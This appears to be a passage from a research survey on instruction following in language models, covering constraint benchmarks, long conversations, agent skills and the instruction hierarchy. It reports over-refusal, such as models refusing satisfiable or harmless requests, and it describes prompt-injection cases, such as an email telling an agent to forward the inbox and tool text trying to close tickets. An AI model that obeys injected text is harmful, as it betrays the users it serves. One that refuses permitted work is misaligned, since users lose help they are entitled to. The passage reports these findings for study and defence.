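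SFT also affects how well reinforcement learning works afterwards. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with several versions of SFT, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. For a small Qwen3 model, the version that scored best after SFT scored worst after reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that SFT teaches a model to imitate another model's text, including some it would rarely produce itself. When the researchers gave less weight to such text during SFT, the final score rose from 13.1% to 38.3%.

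Their main experiments were on puzzles and mathematics, so the effect may differ for constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues got better results on IFEval from a stronger starting model. But the finding is a reason to be wary of choosing instruction data by the score right after SFT, which is how most studies have compared instruction datasets.

None of these studies gives SFT and reinforcement learning the same constrained prompts and equally good checks. For now, the best-supported advantage of reinforcement learning is that it needs a way to check responses but no correct response to copy. Correct responses are scarce for prompts with five or six constraints.

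### Scores in 2026

IFBench scores have risen a great deal since 2025. Ai2 (2026) published results in May from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models:

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (reasoning) | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.3 to 58.6 |

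The best score has hardly changed since. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard the company keeps up to date, now has Grok 4.3 on its medium setting first with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 follow with 82.9%.

The IFBench ranking doesn't follow general ability. On Artificial Analysis's overall index in May, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and close to GPT-5.5's 60, but on IFBench it was about 20 points behind them. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training for programming and tool use improves many other abilities but rarely the one IFBench tests. Models from the same company also tend to have similar IFBench scores, which suggests that a company's training methods affect the score more than model size does.

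Companies may also differ in how much they train on this kind of constraint. IFBench and its training constraints are public, so its scores could rise through targeted training, as IFEval's did. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1 after a short period of such training in 2025, about the same as the lowest-scoring of the Claude models a year later.

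## 2024 to 2026: Failures that remain with many constraints, long conversations and conflicting instructions

The best models now score above 80% on IFBench, but its prompts have at most two constraints. Models do much worse when a request has more, when a conversation runs to dozens of exchanges, or when a developer and a user ask for incompatible things. Training has reduced some of these failures, most clearly those caused by conflicting instructions. There is hardly any evidence yet on very long conversations.

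### Why long lists of constraints fail

If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all *k* constraints with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 73% for three constraints, 59% for five and 35% for ten. Raising the rate for each constraint to 98% would raise the probability of meeting all five from 59% to 90%. A small gain in reliability therefore matters much more for a request with many constraints than for a request with one.

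Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how quickly success falls. The study gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 kinds that a program can check. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" but with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" (the last two constraints contradict nothing, but the first makes almost every sentence difficult). Vasileva fitted one curve to the average share of constraints that models met and another to the share of prompts on which they met all of them:

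$$\text{each met} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1} \qquad \text{all met} = e^{-0.376k} + 0.003$$

The table gives values from these curves. The middle column shows how often models would meet every constraint if they met each one independently and with the average probability.

| Constraints | Each met | All met, if independent | All met, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| 3 | 61% | 23% | 33% |
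| 5 | 52% | 4% | 16% |
| 8 | 41% | 0.1% | 5% |

The last two columns differ widely even though Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent, partly because the averages combine strong and weak models. If one model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time and another 30%, their average is 60%, and independence at that rate predicts that all five will be met 8% of the time. With independent failures within each model, the two would actually average 30%, almost all of it from the stronger one. Within single models, the correlation between failing one constraint and failing another was weak, averaging 0.067.

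Some failures also affected the whole response. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on prompts that could be satisfied were refusals. Raising the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second, so some low scores reflect the test's settings. GPT-5.5 did best, satisfying more than half of the prompts with up to six constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

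Success also depended on the kind of constraint. Across all prompts, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but wrote the required number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. As prompts got longer, success with structural constraints fell twice as fast as success with constraints on wording. Models did worst at constraints they had to track throughout the response.

Telling models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Models handled at most one or two more constraints when they revised their own response, or when they had five attempts and any success counted. Five attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as they would have if the attempts had been independent, because a model tended to fail the same prompts each time.

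### ComplexIF

Vasileva put every constraint in one message, but people often add requirements as they go. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, built tasks that spread them over a conversation:

1. A language model takes a request from an older test and removes its formatting requirements, leaving only the topic.
2. A program draws one to three constraints from IFBench.
3. A model playing the user writes 4 to 10 messages about the topic, with the constraints worked into them.
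4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant and writes up to eight versions of the final response. The task stays in the test only if at least one version meets every constraint.

The tested model receives the whole conversation and writes only the last response. The filter in the fourth step removes impossible tasks but can leave very hard ones. If GPT-5.4 solves a task 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 57%.

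Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every constraint on 48.4% of the 1,245 program-checked tasks. The average success rate was 25.1% overall, falling from 33.4% on tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each extra constraint therefore multiplied the success rate by about 0.61, compared with about 0.69 in Vasileva's curve. With three constraints, the two Gemini models succeeded about half as often as they did with one, and most of the others about a third as often, whether their single-constraint rate was 16% or 41%.

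Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to meet, since models met 33% to 40% of individual constraints whether a task had one, two or three. Vasileva found a decline as constraints were added. The filter may explain the disagreement. A combination containing a very hard constraint is less likely to pass it, so the remaining three-constraint tasks may contain easier constraints.

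Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and the 9-billion-parameter version's from 16.0% to 28.0%, although responses grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Xu and colleagues ran the commercial models with reasoning and most of the open models without it, which makes the main comparison uneven and lowers the overall average.

A second set of 1,471 tasks, based on AdvancedIF, uses rubrics for requirements such as tone or audience. Each task had 6.8 criteria on average, and models met 90.6% of all criteria. If failures were independent, that rate would leave about 51% of tasks fully correct, while the models scored between 53.0% and 76.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but it had an advantage because it wrote the tasks, was one of the three judges, and tasks were included only if it had solved them.

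### Constraints in different parts of a document

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *LIFT* and got results that look much better. Some of their prompts ask for a document with a given outline and attach constraints to particular sections, such as writing the history section in German. Others have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole document. Programs check some constraints, and a language model judges others, including what each section must discuss.

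The last column below shows how a section's score changed as the researchers added constraints to other sections.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document | Change per step as other sections gained constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | –1.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | –0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | –0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | –0.4% |
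| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | –5.5% |

Constraints elsewhere in the document barely lowered the strongest models' scores, while GPT-5 nano's scores fell steadily. This is consistent with the earlier results, because LIFT scores each constraint separately and the other two studies mostly report whether a model met all of them. A model with a 96% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, would meet all 20 only 44% of the time.

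Constraints on the whole document were harder for every strong model, even though those prompts had far fewer constraints. Goldstein and colleagues call this the hardest setting, but GPT-5 nano did better on it. The researchers did not check whether a task's constraints conflicted with one another, so some prompts may be impossible to satisfy. That would be a bigger problem when every constraint applies to the same text.

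Goldstein and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on tasks like these. For comparison, they trained it on IFTrain, the public set of constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
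| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Reward training can therefore reduce failures on requests with many constraints, at least when the test resembles the training tasks. Part of the 40-point gain on LIFT may come from learning what the judge accepts, since the reward used the same scoring method as the test. Neither training set helped much on the other tests. The model trained on IFTrain also wrote much shorter responses to held-out prompts, with the median falling from 114 words to 28.5. Training on LIFT, whose reward covers the content of each section, did not cause this drop.

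Supervised fine-tuning on constraint data raised Tülu 3's IFEval score, but only on prompts with at most three constraints. Neither Vasileva nor Xu and colleagues trained models, so their results can't show whether similar data would help with longer lists of constraints.

### Long conversations

In ComplexIF, conversations of ten user messages were no harder than conversations of four. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the latest one. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer conversations and found a clear decline.

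They collected constraints, such as a limit of 100 words, from real chats and kept only those that most ordinary responses would break. Simulated users then asked 50 questions in a row about their daily lives, and a judge checked every response. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first response to the last, both for the average of 11 models and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

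| When the user gives constraints | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | Over 11% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start and two more later | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% figure partly reflects the number of constraints, because the first response has one to meet and the last has three. But even when both kinds of conversation had three constraints, models did worse if the user had added them one at a time. The figures for constraints given at the start are also uncertain, because the researchers cut off the beginning of any conversation that became too long for a model. Some models may therefore no longer have had the instruction they were supposed to follow. This can't explain the fall in the last row, where the user had always given the current constraints within the previous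 15 exchanges.

The two studies are compatible if the decline is gradual. A fall of 26% over 50 exchanges is about half a percentage point per exchange, or 3 points between the fourth and the tenth, which would be easy to miss in a test where scores are already low.

The studies also differ in who wrote the earlier responses. In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. In SEQUOR, the tested model wrote its own, so after it broke a rule, the conversation contained a response that broke that rule. *IHEval* had already found that earlier rule-breaking responses lower compliance with formatting rules. When the user replaced a constraint in SEQUOR, accuracy returned to about its starting level, even after 40 exchanges. Models can evidently still follow new instructions late in a long conversation, but old instructions gradually lose their effect.

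Instruction data can help with short conversations, as it did when 30 dialogues were added to LIMA's training data. Canaverde and colleagues only tested existing models, and no one has yet shown that more dialogues or reward training would prevent the decline over 50 exchanges.

### Business assistants and agents

Companies usually give an assistant a page or more of instructions about tone, format and permitted subjects. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models as such assistants in five roles, including IT support and support for teachers. Each model answered 600 queries using supplied reference material, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted how often the responses broke the instructions.

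GPT-5 had the fewest violations, 660 (1.1 per query), and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, 1,330 (2.2 per query). GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered 86% of the queries correctly, but GPT-4.1 mini had 1,077 violations and Claude Sonnet 4 had 731. Claude Sonnet 4 may have had an advantage because it was also the judge.

Turning on reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations by 9%, from 1,202 to 1,094. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had 1,061 violations, more than GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning, although Tripathi and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently did better. They did not train any models, and finished models differ in too many ways to show whether the better scores came from instruction data or from rewards.

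Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also reach a goal without following the instructions for reaching it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) studied this with about 500 published skills, which are folders of written instructions for a kind of work. One skill tells agents to use the current command for the Hugging Face website instead of the old one, and to log in only through a particular setting. The researchers made about 1,000 tasks from the skills and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade each result twice, once for reaching the goal and once for following the skill's instructions.

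They also ran every task without the skill. Agents still followed many of the instructions, because these matched what they would have done anyway. The last column below shows how much of the gap between these scores and a perfect score the skill closed. Opus 4.8, for example, gained 28.2 of a possible 40.2 points.

| Model | Goal reached, with skill | Instructions followed, without skill | Instructions followed, with skill | Share of gap closed |
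|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 85.9 | 72% |
| GLM 5.1 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.6 | 51.9 | 81.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 22% |

Kimi K2.6 scored 92 for reaching the goal, but it behaved almost the same with the instructions as without them. A test that measured only the finished work would barely distinguish it from GPT-5.4. This matters because an agent that ignores a company's conventions can leave code that is unsafe or hard to maintain. Claude models may have benefited from having a Claude model as judge, but that wouldn't explain the gap between GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

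Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest that the weaker models' training lacked relevant data. They did not test this, so it is still unknown whether more instruction data or reward training would make these agents follow a skill more closely.

### Whose instruction comes first

A typical record in Natural Instructions, P3 or Self-Instruct has one instruction and doesn't identify who gave it. Such records can teach a model to follow an instruction, but not which one to follow when two conflict. Chatbots and agents need this ability because their input comes from several sources. The developer writes a system message, the user writes requests, and tools return web pages or emails that anyone could have written. In an attack called prompt injection, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger.

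In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the system message first, the user second and text from tools last. The training data had to include lower-ranking instructions that were acceptable as well as ones that weren't, or the model might have learned to ignore users altogether.

For cases where the lower-ranking instruction was acceptable, the researchers had a model write a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. They split the request between the system message and the user's message, and used the response to the full request as the correct output. For conflicts, the correct output was often the response that the model would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. In one record, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an instruction to become a greeting bot and print a greeting.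 The correct output is a list of the text's verbs. Where the model could not ignore the conflicting instruction, the correct output was a refusal.

Wallace and colleagues used these records in both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model's defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, rose by over 30% even though the new data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests. The experiment is good evidence that instruction data can teach an order of priority if the records include senders and conflicts, but it doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of reinforcement learning.

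Ordinary instruction tuning teaches much less about priority. *IHEval* compares models on nine tasks with all the instructions in one message and with a lower-ranking instruction that conflicts with the main one:

| Model | One message | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 14.0 |

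Llama 3.1 70B did best of these models when instructions didn't conflict, but worst when they did. The paper suggests that GPT-4o did well because of OpenAI's work on which instructions take priority. That seems likely, but outsiders can't check what went into its training.

Newer models are much better, but the improvement is uneven. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asks for something the system message forbids, and in others, a tool returns text meant to change what the model does for the user.

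| Model | System message over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Grok 4.20 was near the top of the IFBench ranking in May, yet it followed text from tools in over a third of these conflicts. A model can evidently be good at meeting constraints and still follow ones it should ignore. Models resisted 94% of attempts to make them close other customers' support tickets, but only 46% of attempts to change the language of their response. A model can sometimes pass by refusing, so a high score doesn't always mean it helped the user.

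Developers can prevent some of these failures without training, though not in every model. When McCauley and colleagues strengthened the system message, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance in direct conflicts with users rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. In the other kind of conflict, detailed warnings about tool output raised Grok 4.20's compliance from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen3 235B's stayed at about 5%.

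*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) divides eight models into three groups. Some favour the system message, some favour the user, and some treat instructions from both the same. Llama 3.1 8B usually obeyed the user. Changing its internal activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. The model evidently had some internal record of the competing instructions but didn't normally use it as intended.

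*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy to five levels and treats violations at the top as more serious. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduces IH-Challenge, a training dataset that OpenAI reports makes models better at following the hierarchy and resisting prompt injection.

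Training a model with rewards requires a reliable way to check whether it followed the right instruction when instructions conflict, and a language model may be a poor judge of this. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that language-model judges often prefer a response that obeys the user and violates the system message. On conflicts taken from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing, so training on their judgments could teach a model the wrong order of priority. Researchers can avoid this problem by using conflicts with checkable answers. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes one such dataset, VerIH, which has been used for reinforcement learning. Its system and user constraints sometimes agree and sometimes conflict.
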